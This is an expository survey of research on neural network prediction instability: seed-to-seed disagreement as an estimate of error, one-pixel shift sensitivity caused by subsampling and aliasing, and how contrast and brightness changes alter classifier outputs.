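In the example of 100 photographs, the runs made 42 errors per 100. Two random runs also disagree on 42% of those photographs, because the probability that one predicts "cat" and the other "dog" is 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. Under class-wise calibration, the true labels among photographs with the same split of votes occur in the same proportions as the votes, so a run's prediction differs from the true label as often as it differs from another run's prediction. This holds for every split, so the error rate equals the disagreement rate across the whole population.

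If two training runs of a network disagree about as often as each one is wrong, the network's error can be estimated without labels by training it twice and counting disagreements. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that this worked well for several kinds of image network on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. Nakkiran and Bansal had earlier reported that disagreement and error were nearly equal for networks trained on separate datasets. The result was more surprising for networks trained on the same data, because one might expect them to share most of their mistakes.

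Jiang and colleagues trained 100 networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When only the starting weights differed, the average error was 33.7% and the average disagreement was 30.7%. When only the data order differed, the figures were 33.5% and 30.2%. Changing the width, depth or batch size changed the error slightly, and disagreement rose or fell with it.

Nakkiran and Bansal had already shown that error and disagreement differ on individual images, with disagreement higher than error on many images and lower on many others. This rules out a simpler explanation, that all runs get the easy images right and guess at random on the rest, because error and disagreement would then match on every image. If 30% of runs call a photograph a cat and the other 70% call it a dog, disagreement is 42%, but the error is 70% if it is a cat and 30% if it is a dog. Calibration makes these differences cancel across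 many photographs.

Jiang and colleagues also prove that when calibration is imperfect, the gap between error and disagreement can't exceed a measure of how miscalibrated the votes are. This limit is loose; in the experiment with varied starting weights, it allowed a gap of 9.8 points, but the actual gap was 3.0.

### Kirsch and Gal's objection

Circularity limits the method's use. Disagreement is guaranteed to equal error only if the runs are calibrated on the data being tested, and checking calibration requires labels. Kirsch and Gal (2022) point out in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* that anyone who has those labels can measure the error directly. Jiang and colleagues added this caveat to the final version of their paper after reading a draft of the critique.

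Kirsch and Gal found that networks were less well calibrated on new data than on familiar data, which is evidence against avoiding the problem by assuming that calibration carries over. They tested 25 networks trained on CIFAR-10, using the ordinary test images and also CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. On both test sets, calibration also got worse as they included images on which the networks disagreed more, which are the images where an estimate of error would be most useful.

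In the same experiment, Kirsch and Gal found that error rose almost linearly with disagreement, so their results don't show that disagreement is uninformative. They object that the calibration measures don't explain this pattern, so users can't tell from the theorem when to rely on the pattern.

The method also fails completely for a training procedure without randomness, because its runs never disagree, whatever their error.

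### Does disagreement match error in published results?

The 2021 results from Bhojanapalli and colleagues allow a check on five image datasets. The table also includes four language tasks from Zhou and colleagues' five-seed study of RoBERTa-large.

| Dataset or task | Error | Churn | Churn divided by error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6.0% | 5.7% | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-100 | 26.7% | 26.8% | 1.00 |
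| SVHN | 12.8% | 14.3% | 1.11 |
| ImageNet | 24.0% | 15.2% | 0.63 |
| iNaturalist | 39.0% | 27.0% | 0.69 |
| QNLI | 5.5% | 3.2% | 0.58 |
| QQP | 8.0% | 4.0% | 0.50 |
| SST-2 | 4.3% | 1.9% | 0.44 |
| BoolQ | 15.0% | 5.2% | 0.35 |

Churn and error rates are close on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the datasets on which Jiang and colleagues mainly tested the idea. Elsewhere, churn is well below error. Using churn to estimate error without labels would give about 15% on ImageNet instead of 24%, and about 5% on BoolQ instead of 15%.

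Calibration would make the two rates equal, so the runs in these last six rows aren't calibrated. They agree on wrong answers too often. For the language models, a likely reason is that every run started from the same pretrained weights and kept some of the same mistakes. The ImageNet and iNaturalist networks started from random weights, so they need another explanation. Jiang and colleagues' main experiments used networks that fitted their training data almost perfectly, which networks trained on larger datasets may not do. Wrong or ambiguous labels could also contribute, since every run may give the same answer and a bad label would count it as wrong.

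Jordan's result for ImageNet doesn't depend on calibration, because the population estimate uses only the measured variation in accuracy and in each image's result. The estimate therefore remains valid even though churn is far below the error rate.

Baek and colleagues proposed a more flexible method in 2022 that doesn't need disagreement to equal error. On many datasets, when different networks' accuracy on unfamiliar data is plotted against their accuracy on familiar data, the points lie near a straight line after a suitable transformation. Agreement between pairs of networks, plotted the same way, often follows a line with the same slope and intercept. Measuring agreement doesn't require labels, so one can find the line from unlabelled data and use it to estimate a network's accuracy on unfamiliar data from its accuracy on familiar data.

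*Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) tests this method on fine-tuned versions of CLIP, an image model, and of the language models GPT-2 and OPT. The method worked reliably only when each copy had a newly randomised output layer. If the copies differed only in data order, they agreed too often on unfamiliar data. On distorted CIFAR-10 images, for example, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 37% with different data orders and 15% with different output layers. In networks trained from scratch for many epochs, any source of randomness was enough, evidently because small differences had more time to grow than in light fine-tuning.

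### When runs really do differ in quality

Jordan's conclusion that seeds are nearly equally good applies to well-trained, stable networks tested on data similar to their training data. Outside those conditions, some seeds produced better networks than others.

| Training and test data | Standard deviation on the test set (points) | Estimate for the population (points) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 0.149 | 0.033 |
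| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned on MRPC | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned on MRPC | 2.24 | 2.08 |

After only four epochs, independent errors would produce a standard deviation of 0.22 points, but Jordan measured 0.56, so most of the variation came from real differences between networks. A learning rate that is too high has a similar effect in long runs. Doubling it from its best value raised the test-set standard deviation only from 0.148 to 0.168 points but increased the estimated distribution-wise variance fivefold.

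In the MRPC task, a model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and BERT-large on it 1,000 times each. Test scores varied noticeably for both models, but for different reasons. With BERT-base, most of the variation came from chance in which test items were used. The 15% of seeds that scored highest on one set of items were only 0.09 points better than average on another. With BERT-large, the variance that would remain with unlimited test data was about 100 times as large, because fine-tuning sometimes went badly wrong. Retraining BERT-large several times and keeping the best copy is therefore worthwhile, as Dodge and colleagues recommended in 2020, whereas doing the same with BERT-base mostly selects copies that happened to do well on those test items.

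Networks trained by a stable process can still differ in accuracy on unfamiliar data. Jordan tested the 1,000 ImageNet networks on four other collections of images. The estimated standard deviation in true accuracy was 0.071 percentage points on ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs meant to resemble the original test set. It was 0.179 on ObjectNet, 0.181 on ImageNet-R, which includes many drawings and other renditions, and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch. The variance on sketches was nearly 60 times that on ordinary ImageNet photographs. Among 50 such networks, one would expect at least one pair to differ by more than a point in true accuracy on sketches.

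The networks that did best on one shifted dataset were usually no better on the others. Only accuracies on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch were more than very weakly correlated ($R^2$ = 0.14), probably because both datasets contain sketch-like pictures. This suggests that the seed affects how well a network handles particular kinds of unfamiliar images rather than unfamiliar images in general. Jordan found no explanation for why the variance increases when the data shift.

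### Tests on newer models

A very large test set removes most of the luck from a comparison, so any variation that remains must come from training. *Straight to Zero* (2025) describes such a comparison for language models with 111 million weights, each evaluated on 1.1 billion tokens. With five seeds per setting, the loss varied very little between runs, except when the highest learning rate was held constant throughout training. In that setting, the loss sometimes jumped, and some runs never fully recovered. Both results concern loss rather than accuracy, but they fit Jordan's findings.

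Other recent models varied in accuracy far more than chance would explain. *Projected Distillation* (2026) reports that three copies of a language model trained on mathematics, differing only in their training seed, scored 74.9%, 31.1% and 68.8% on MATH-500. The best and worst copies were 219 correct answers apart. Chance alone would typically have separated them by only about 22, even if they had disagreed on all 500 problems. Resampling the answers of one trained copy typically moved its score by only about 0.6 points on the larger tests.

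The Greek-language models that Kirouane and Petrocheilos trained with three seeds were also genuinely different. Their scores on 1,000 items had a standard deviation of 4.4 points, whereas a simple accuracy score of about 74% would have had a standard deviation of at most 1.4 points if the errors had been independent. Adding test questions can't average out differences between runs, so researchers need more runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would have needed about 11 runs of each of two training recipes to reliably detect a 6.3-point difference between them, and about 40 runs of each to detect a 3.2-point difference.

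*The FID Lottery* separates the effect of retraining an image generator from the effect of generating a new batch of images with the same model. With 25 training seeds and ten batches from each, the standard deviation of the quality score was 0.438 between trained models and 0.137 between batches from the same model. Most of the variation therefore came from training, though it was still small, at about 1.3% of the average score.

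Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, repeated Jordan's split-half test with a measure other than accuracy. They trained ten small networks on handwritten digits. For each image, they used a program that tries to prove that no change below a given size can alter the network's label. The networks' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.057 percentage points, partly because Le and Cao stopped training each network when it reached 99.4%. But the share of images with a proof had a standard deviation of up to 28.9 points.

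These differences carried over to new images. When Le and Cao split 100 test images into two halves, the networks' results on the two halves correlated at 0.966 or higher, compared with 0.031 for accuracy in Jordan's experiment. The lowest correlation was 0.311 on photographs of the Martian surface, which the networks classified by whether they showed frost, but this figure is very imprecise because it comes from ten networks and 50 images per half. The program also had only five minutes per image, so some of the variation may reflect how easy a network is to analyse rather than how stable its predictions are.

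## Why does shifting an image by a pixel change the prediction?

To save computation, most image networks keep their intermediate results only at fixed positions, and a one-pixel shift changes which results fall on those positions. The later layers then receive different numbers even though the picture looks the same. In tests first published in 2018, shifting an ordinary crop of a photograph by one pixel changed the predicted class 5% to 14% of the time, depending on the network. Newer designs can remove almost all of this sensitivity to artificial shifts, but shifts from a moving camera are harder to handle.

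### Why engineers expected position not to matter

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image. Each filter detects a local pattern, such as an edge or, in deeper layers, an eye. It produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that shows how well the pattern matches at each position. The filter is the same everywhere, so if the eye moves three pixels to the right, the high number in the feature map does too. Many networks end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map with its average. The average depends on how strongly the pattern is present, but not on where it is.

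Azulay and Weiss trace this reasoning to Kunihiko Fukushima, who designed a forerunner of convolutional networks in the 1980s, and give a short proof. Let $r(x)$ be a filter's response at position $x$. Shifting the image by $\delta$ turns the response into $r(x-\delta)$, and the total stays the same:

$$\sum_x r(x-\delta) = \sum_x r(x)$$

Both sides add up the same numbers in a different order. The proof still holds if the network applies the same function to every number, such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. It also holds for any number of layers and any weights, so it covers untrained networks and images unlike any in the training set. But it assumes that nothing is lost or added at the edges of the image.

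To test the result, Azulay and Weiss trained two small networks on CIFAR-10. Both were right about 80% of the time, but only one used subsampling, which keeps only a fraction of the positions in a feature map. The network without subsampling was perfectly stable under shifts, even when the photographs were smaller than any it had seen in training. Azulay and Weiss consider this solution impractical for large images because every layer has to process every position.

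### What goes wrong when a network skips positions

A layer with a stride of two keeps every second position in each direction, leaving a quarter of the values. This saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the image.

Suppose a detector responds only when an eye is exactly at the centre of its filter, so its feature map contains a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. If the next layer keeps only even positions, moving the eye one pixel, from position 6 to position 7, changes the total of the remaining values from 1 to 0.

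Zhang gives a similar example for max-pooling, a common form of subsampling that keeps the largest value in each small block. In the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, the largest values in successive pairs are 0, 1, 0, 1. After a one-pixel shift, each pair contains a 0 and a 1, so the largest values are 1, 1, 1, 1 and their total doubles from 2 to 4.

The effect of subsampling builds up with depth. Zhang measured this in a network with five pooling layers. Before any subsampling, the feature maps shifted exactly with the image. After the first pooling layer, they did so only for shifts of an even number of pixels, and each later pooling layer doubled the required step. After five layers, exact stability is guaranteed only for shifts that are multiples of 32 pixels in both directions. Azulay and Weiss put the step at 60 pixels for one network they tested, so the guarantee covers only one in 3,600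 possible shifts. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) reports the same pattern in accuracy, which peaks when the shift matches the pooling stride and dips in between.

### When skipping positions does no harm

Subsampling can lose important information when the values change quickly from one position to the next. In the row 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, keeping every second value gives either all ones or all zeros, depending on where you start. In a row that rises and falls gently, the skipped values can be worked out from their neighbours.

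The sampling theorem, associated with Harry Nyquist and Claude Shannon, states that regular samples determine a signal completely if all its frequencies are below half the sampling rate. With a stride of two, every wavelength in the feature map must therefore be longer than four pixels to meet this condition. Shorter wavelengths become indistinguishable from longer ones after sampling, an effect known as aliasing.

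Azulay and Weiss call a feature map "shiftable" if its value at every position can be reconstructed from the positions $x_i$ that the network keeps:

$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i)$$

Here $B$ is a fixed function that interpolates between the kept values. Adding up both sides over all positions gives

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x-x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i)$$

where $K$ is the same for every kept position. The total of the kept values is therefore a fixed fraction of the full total, which a shift doesn't change. The individual values still change when the eye moves from an even to an odd position, but global average pooling uses only their total.

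The eye detector in the example fails this test because its response is too sharp. A detector that responds more gradually as the eye nears the centre can pass it. Training could in principle produce such detectors, but standard training does not require them.

### How often one pixel changed the label

Azulay and Weiss measured the effect on 1,000 random photographs from ImageNet, using six trained networks that they downloaded from two software libraries, Keras and PyTorch. They used four ways of making a pair of nearly identical images:

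- **Crop:** They moved a random square crop by one pixel diagonally.
- **Black frame:** They shrank the photograph until its shorter side was 100 pixels, placed it in a black image of 224 by 224 pixels, and moved it by one pixel.
- **Filled frame:** They did the same but filled the black area with colours blended from nearby pixels.
- **Resizing:** They kept the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel.

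The table shows their results for individual networks under the crop and black-frame tests. The last two columns give the mean absolute change in the probability of the originally predicted class.

| Network | Label changes, crop | Label changes, black frame | Change in probability, crop (points) | Change in probability, black frame (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% | 2.7 | 3.0 |
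| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% | 5.8 | 9.3 |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% | 4.0 | 8.6 |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% | 4.5 | 7.9 |

The two versions of ResNet50 have nearly the same design, but one changed its label more than twice as often as the other under ordinary cropping. With 1,000 photographs, chance would be very unlikely to produce that gap, so details of training or implementation must matter too. Near-ties can't fully explain the instability, because in the black-frame test the probability from PyTorch's ResNet50 changed by 8.6 percentage points on average, including the 80% of photographs that kept their label.

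Azulay and Weiss also trained classifiers on the output of intermediate layers. Classifiers that used early layers changed their prediction less than 5% of the time after a one-pixel shift, and the rate rose with depth. This fits the subsampling explanation, although deeper layers come after more nonlinear steps such as ReLU, which can also cause aliasing.

### Is the black frame an unfair test?

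The networks had never trained on small photographs surrounded by black, so the 29% figure may be a poor guide to normal use. Azulay and Weiss reply that a network could make the same prediction for any pattern and its shifted copy, or only for patterns that resemble its training images. A network that met the first, stricter standard would pass the black-frame test however strange the images looked, so the test shows that these networks don't meet it.

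They also varied the size of the embedded photograph. At close to full size, a one-pixel change altered the prediction about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% at 100 pixels for the newer networks. But a larger photograph also leaves a smaller black frame, so this experiment can't separate the effect of unfamiliar object sizes from that of the frame.

A further experiment avoids the problem by using no frames. For each of 1,000 photographs, Azulay and Weiss measured how closely its internal features in ResNet50 matched those of its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, then moved a crop by one pixel, as before. The label almost never changed for the photographs most similar to the training images, but it changed nearly 30% of the time for the least similar. Three different networks gave much the same result. The objection is partly right, because the black frame does make images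 unfamiliar, but some ordinary photographs are also unfamiliar, and the networks are just as unstable on them.

This also explains why data augmentation had not solved the problem. These networks had trained on random crops, which showed them the same photographs at many positions, but the photographs themselves varied little. When Azulay and Weiss marked the eyes in ImageNet's pictures of Tibetan terriers, they found that almost all were centred close-ups of the dog's face. A network can fit such pictures perfectly by learning to ignore small shifts of large, centred faces, without learning anything about a small dog in the corner of a garden. In a follow-up on CIFAR-10, augmentation made networks more stable mainly within the range of sizes and positions used in training.

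Networks also tend to be less confident about unfamiliar photographs, and less confident predictions flip more easily whatever the cause. Azulay and Weiss found that one network's confidence predicted how stable other networks would be, but apparently less well than similarity to the training images did.

*Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Kauderer-Abrams, 2018) found that augmentation mattered more than the number of convolution and pooling layers in small networks trained on handwritten digits. A network with a single convolution layer, trained on shifted digits, was more stable than a deeper one trained only on centred digits. This result is compatible with the earlier one, though it seems to conflict with it. Augmentation had covered nearly everything in the test, because the test digits looked like the training digits and were shifted by at most ten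 pixels in each direction, as in training.

### Blurring before subsampling

The standard remedy in signal processing is to blur a signal before subsampling it, which removes detail too fine for the remaining samples to represent. Engineers had largely abandoned this in neural networks because max-pooling gave better accuracy than averaging. Zhang showed in 2019 that a network can combine max-pooling with blurring. The layer computes the maximum at every position, blurs the result, and then subsamples it. In the earlier example, the two versions of the row now give 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The values still differ, but both versions add up to 3.

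On ImageNet, adding blur to ResNet50 raised shift consistency by 0.8 to 2.1 percentage points, with stronger blurs helping more. Doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. Blur also raised accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, even though blurring discards information. On CIFAR-10, blur improved consistency less when the network was trained with augmentation. In a network trained without augmentation, the strongest blur raised consistency from 88.1% to 98.1%. In one trained with random shifts, consistency rose from 96.6% to 98.8%, but accuracy on shifted images fell from 93.8% to 93.2%.

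Azulay and Weiss put Zhang's ImageNet networks through their own tests and found a smaller improvement than they had hoped for. One-pixel shifts in the black-frame test still changed about 15% of labels, and up to 20% of labels changed on the most unusual photographs under ordinary cropping. They blame the nonlinear steps that follow the blur, and illustrate the problem with a single bright pixel:

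| Step | Pixel in fourth place | Pixel in third place | Totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original row | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 and 1 |
| After blurring | 0, 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0 | 1, 4, 6, 4, 1, 0, 0 | 16 and 16 |
| Every second value | 0, 4, 4, 0 | 1, 6, 1, 0 | 8 and 8 |
| Subtract 5, then apply ReLU | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 and 1 |

The blur works, because the totals still match after subsampling. But the two rows contain different values, and only one has a value above the threshold of 5. (Azulay and Weiss print 6 in the last row, the value before the subtraction, which makes the gap larger.) Whether this happens in a real network depends on its learned weights, so blurring alone can't guarantee stability.

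### Letting the image choose the grid

With a stride of two, a row of pixels can be subsampled in two ways, by keeping the even positions or the odd ones. An ordinary network always keeps the same positions. *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) introduces adaptive polyphase sampling, which keeps whichever set has the larger sum of squares.

In the row 5, 1, 2, 0, one set is (5, 2) and the other is (1, 0). Shifting the row one place to the right, with the last value moving to the front, gives 0, 5, 1, 2, and the sets become (0, 1) and (5, 2). An ordinary network would keep (5, 2) before the shift and (0, 1) after it, but the adaptive method keeps (5, 2) both times. The same argument applies to a two-dimensional image, which has four sets to choose from.

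Because the kept values are identical, ReLU can't make them differ. The method therefore works exactly, even in an untrained network and on images unlike the training data. A tie between two sets could cause an inconsistent choice, but this hardly ever happens with real images. The guarantee holds only if the shift is a whole number of pixels, because a half-pixel shift creates new values that belong to neither set. The shift must also be circular, so that pixels pushed off one edge reappear at the opposite edge.

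### Transformers and the patch grid

Many newer image models are vision transformers, which cut the image into square patches, often 16 pixels wide, and process each patch as a unit. This is equivalent to applying filters with a stride equal to the patch width, so a one-pixel shift changes the contents of every patch. Transformers also usually add a code for each patch's position, which makes their output depend even more on how the image lines up with the grid. *Phase Marginalization for Patch-Grid Instability in Vision Transformers* (2026) treats the patch grid as a distinct source of aliasing and averages a model's predictions over several positions of the grid.

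Michaeli and Soudry redesigned a transformer to remove aliasing at every step. They started from XCiT, which has an unusual form of attention, the operation by which transformers combine information from different patches. Ordinary attention compares every patch with every other patch. XCiT instead compares channels, where a channel is one of the features describing each patch, taken across the whole image. For two channels $K_i$ and $V_j$, such a comparison has the form

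$$\sum_n K_i(n)\,V_j(n)$$

where $n$ runs over the patches. Shifting the image by a whole patch only reorders the terms, as in the proof for global average pooling. Michaeli and Soudry prove that the sum also stays the same for shifts by a fraction of a patch, provided that the channels contain no frequencies too fine for the grid.

The rest of the redesign aims to meet that condition. The network subsamples the image gradually instead of cutting it into patches in one step, and it removes fine ripples before each reduction. It applies each nonlinear function on a temporarily finer grid and filters the result before returning to the original grid. It also omits the position codes.

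They compared three versions of XCiT-Small on ImageNet, using cyclic shifts.

| | Original | Adaptive sampling | Alias-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.0% | 81.3% | 81.8% |
| Shift consistency, whole pixels | 91.4% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| Shift consistency, half pixels | 89.8% | 94.0% | 99.4% |
| Correct at every whole-pixel shift of up to 6 pixels | 70.9% | 81.3% | 81.3% |
| Training time on eight graphics processors | 69 hours | 98 hours | 487 hours |

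With adaptive sampling, whole-pixel shifts changed none of the predictions, as the theory predicts, but half-pixel shifts still changed 6% of them. The alias-free version handled both kinds of shift almost equally well. It was 0.2 points less accurate than the original, a difference that a new seed could plausibly cause. Its main drawback was that it took seven times as long to train.

When an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every position within six pixels, the original network's accuracy fell by about 11 points and the alias-free version's fell by half a point.

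### Why a real camera is harder

The guarantee for adaptive sampling depends on the shifted image containing exactly the same pixels as the original, as it does after a cyclic shift. But when a camera turns slightly, one strip of the scene leaves the picture and a new strip enters on the other side. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that each layer can amplify these small differences at the borders and spread them further into the image. This can change the output even in a network that doesn't subsample.

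In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested realistic shifts by moving a crop window within a larger photograph. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs in which the main object stayed fully visible in every crop. Their models included DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, both trained on huge image collections, and a 2023 convolutional network that uses the alias-free approach.

| Model | A random one-pixel shift changes the label | At least one one-pixel shift changes the label | At least one one-pixel shift changes the closest match |
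|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| Alias-free convolutional network | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

The paper's headline claim, that a one-pixel shift affects about 40% of images in leading models, comes from the last column and doesn't refer to labels. Shifman and Weiss used each model's internal features to find the most similar photograph among 1,300 others of the same class, and checked whether a shift changed which photograph came first. That matters for image search and other systems built on such features. But among 1,300 pictures of, say, golf balls, many will be almost equally similar, so even a small change in the features can change which one ranks first. The corresponding figure for DINOv2's labels is 6.6%.

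Training on more data didn't reliably help. OpenCLIP was trained on about 2 billion captioned images, but its labels were no more stable than those of ResNet50, which was trained only on ImageNet. The alias-free network was the most stable of the four, even though its guarantee covers only cyclic shifts. Michaeli and Soudry likewise found that their alias-free transformer was more stable under realistic shifts than the other transformers they tested.

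Shifman and Weiss also propose a method that works with any trained model. It gives every possible crop of a certain size a score based only on the pixels inside it, and passes the highest-scoring crop to the model. If the camera moves by one pixel, the same crop is usually still somewhere in the picture and still has the highest score, so the model receives exactly the same input. The method can fail only if the winning crop is close to the edge. For an image $n$ pixels wide, crops $k$ pixels wide and shifts of up to $\Delta$ pixels, the share of images on which some shift changes the output is at most

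$$1-\left(\frac{n-k+1-2\Delta}{n-k+1+2\Delta}\right)^2$$

This assumes that the winning crop is equally likely to be anywhere in the image. With crops of 140 pixels from an image of 224, the limit for one-pixel shifts is 9%. DINOv2 did much better than this limit because it often gives the same label even when the crop changes. The share of photographs whose label could change under some one-pixel shift fell from 6.6% to 1.2%, while accuracy fell from 84.1% to 82.4%. The score doesn't need to locate the object, since a score based on a random filter worked about as well. Smaller crops would strengthen the guarantee but show the model less of the picture. The method covers only whole-pixel shifts, and its guarantee weakens quickly as the shifts get larger.

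### Vision-language models

Vision-language models give text answers to questions about images. Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025), in *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, give the example of a model that correctly identified two monarch butterflies in a picture but changed its answer from "yes" to "no" when the picture moved two pixels to the left. They also tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on 560 images with cyclic sideways shifts of up to 16 pixels. A single shift changed GPT-4o's answer 8% of the time and Gemini's 7% of the time, but at least one shift changed the answer for 19% of the images with GPT-4o and 17% with Gemini.

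In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) used the same two measures on newer models. Their main experiments tested Qwen3-VL-2B, a small open model, on multiple-choice questions about roughly 14,000 images. They took the model's most probable option as its answer, so random text generation could not affect the result. For each image, they made eight cyclic shifts of 4 to 16 pixels and eight versions with a border added or cropped away.

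Their instance flip rate is the ordinary flip rate, counted over all trials. Their image vulnerability is the share of images for which at least one trial changed the answer:

$$\text{IV} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat{y}(x') \neq \hat{y}(x) \text{ for at least one altered copy } x'\right]$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of images and $\hat{y}(x)$ is the model's answer for image $x$. Vulnerability resembles ambiguity between models, since adding more altered copies can only raise it.

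| Alteration | Instance flip rate | Image vulnerability |
|---|---|---|
| Shift | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Padding or cropping | 6.5% | 16.9% |
| Rotation by 30 degrees either way | 12.2% | 16.6% |

The changes are concentrated in a minority of images. Over eight shifts, the answer changed at least once for 16.8% of images, compared with the roughly 40% expected if every image had the same independent 6.2% chance of a changed answer on each shift. Among the images that did change, an average of about three of the eight shifts changed the answer.

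Most of these prediction changes did not show up in overall accuracy, and the same is true when the seed changes. In one set of 27,944 shifted trials, 694 right answers became wrong and 618 wrong answers became right. Nearly 5% of the trials switched between right and wrong, but accuracy fell by less than 0.3 percentage points.

Wani and colleagues compared two sizes of Gemma 3, another open model, and found that the larger one was more accurate but less stable. Accuracy rose from 47% with 4 billion weights to 53% with 12 billion, while the share of images for which at least one shift changed the answer rose from 22.9% to 35.5%.

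Wani and colleagues also measured how far altering an image moved its embedding, the numbers in the model's final layer. They compared this movement with the average distance between the embeddings of unrelated images. In Qwen3-VL-2B, a shift moved the embedding by about 4% of that distance, and rotation by about 9%. Writing an instruction such as "Answer is B" on the image moved it by 78%, yet the model's answer stayed the same in about four out of five of those trials, so checking only the answers would miss the movement in those cases.

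The 78% figure probably overstates the hidden change. It comes from the embedding of a free-form answer, so it partly reflects differences in wording. The same measurement in the smaller Gemma 3 model gave only about 18%. Some movement is also expected, because a model must represent an object's position in order to describe it. Simple shifts moved the embedding very little on average, but still changed the answer for one image in six.

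## What do contrast and brightness changes do to predictions and confidence?

Changing a photograph's contrast or brightness strengthens or weakens the patterns that a network responds to, which can change its confidence, its predicted class or both. Small changes rarely alter the predicted class. Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, found that raising contrast or brightness by 10% changed between 0.7% and 3.7% of convolutional networks' predictions, depending on the dataset. Strong changes cause many more errors, and networks trained identically except for the random seed can then have noticeably different error rates.

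### Contrast and brightness in a linear classifier

Suppose that pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white) and that an image's mean value is $\mu$. A contrast change scales every pixel's distance from the mean by a factor $c$, while a brightness change adds the same constant $b$ to every pixel:

$$x_i' = \mu + c\,(x_i - \mu) \qquad \text{or} \qquad x_i' = x_i + b$$

At $c = 0.5$ the image looks faded, and at $c = 0$ it is a uniform grey.

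The simplest classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and adds a constant $a$. With two classes, it predicts the first class if this score $s$ is positive, and its probability for that class is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. After a contrast change, the score is

$$s(c) = c\sum_i w_i(x_i - \mu) + \mu\sum_i w_i + a$$

Contrast scales only the first term, which measures how well the image's pattern matches the weights. A brightness change adds $b\sum_i w_i$ to the score. This amount is zero if the weights add up to zero, as in an edge detector that subtracts the pixels on one side from those on the other.

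Suppose, for example, that the pattern contributes 4 to one photograph's score and everything else contributes −1, so that $s = 4c - 1$.

| Contrast $c$ | Score | Probability of the first class | Predicted class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5 | 99% | First |
| 1 | 3 | 95% | First |
| 0.5 | 1 | 73% | First |
| 0.2 | −0.2 | 45% | Second |

The label flips at $c = 0.25$. As the contrast falls, the pattern counts for less, and the −1, which favours the second class whatever the pattern, eventually outweighs it. If that constant were +1, no loss of contrast would flip the label. Raising the contrast to 1.5 makes the classifier more confident even though it adds no information to the photograph.

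A 10% reduction in contrast lowers the probability only from 95% to 93%, but it would flip the label of a borderline photograph. For example, if the score were $4c - 3.8$, the same reduction would lower the probability of the first class from 55% to 45%.

### Why real networks are harder to predict

In the linear example, fading the photograph can flip the label only once. A network with nonlinear steps such as ReLU can flip the label and then flip it back. Take another invented score:

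$$s(c) = 1 - 4\max(0,\, c - 0.2) + 8\max(0,\, c - 0.6)$$

Each maximum stands for an internal unit that responds only above a certain contrast. The score is 1 at full contrast, −0.6 at $c = 0.6$ and 1 again at $c = 0.2$, so the model predicts the second class only at intermediate contrasts. A real network has many thousands of such units, which switch on and off at different contrasts.

The effect of a contrast change also depends on the network's normalisation layers, which shift and rescale the numbers inside it to a standard range. Some types use the mean and spread of the current image, so they can cancel much of a uniform change in contrast. Batch normalisation, common in convolutional networks, instead uses averages stored during training, so it doesn't adjust to a faded image, and later layers may receive values unlike those they received in training.

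Brightening can also destroy information. Software sets any pixel value above 1 to 1, so two slightly different shades of pale cloud may both become pure white.

### The ImageNet-P and ImageNet-C benchmarks

Because theory can't say how often labels will flip, researchers measure it. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned each ImageNet test photograph into short sequences of more than 30 frames. In the brightness sequences, each frame differs slightly in brightness from the one before. Their flip probability is the share of neighbouring frames with different labels:

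$$\text{FP} = \frac{F_1 + F_2 + \dots + F_m}{m(n-1)}$$

where $F_i$ is the number of times the label changes from one frame to the next in sequence $i$, $m$ is the number of sequences and $n$ is the number of frames in each. They call this benchmark ImageNet-P. They use "flip rate" for a network's flip probability divided by that of AlexNet, an influential network from 2012, whereas elsewhere the term means the share of changed predictions itself.

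AlexNet changed its label on 4.89% of brightness steps. ResNet-50 did so 62% as often, or on about 3% of steps. Over 30 steps, ResNet-50 therefore averages nearly one label change per photograph, although the changes may be concentrated in a minority of photographs.

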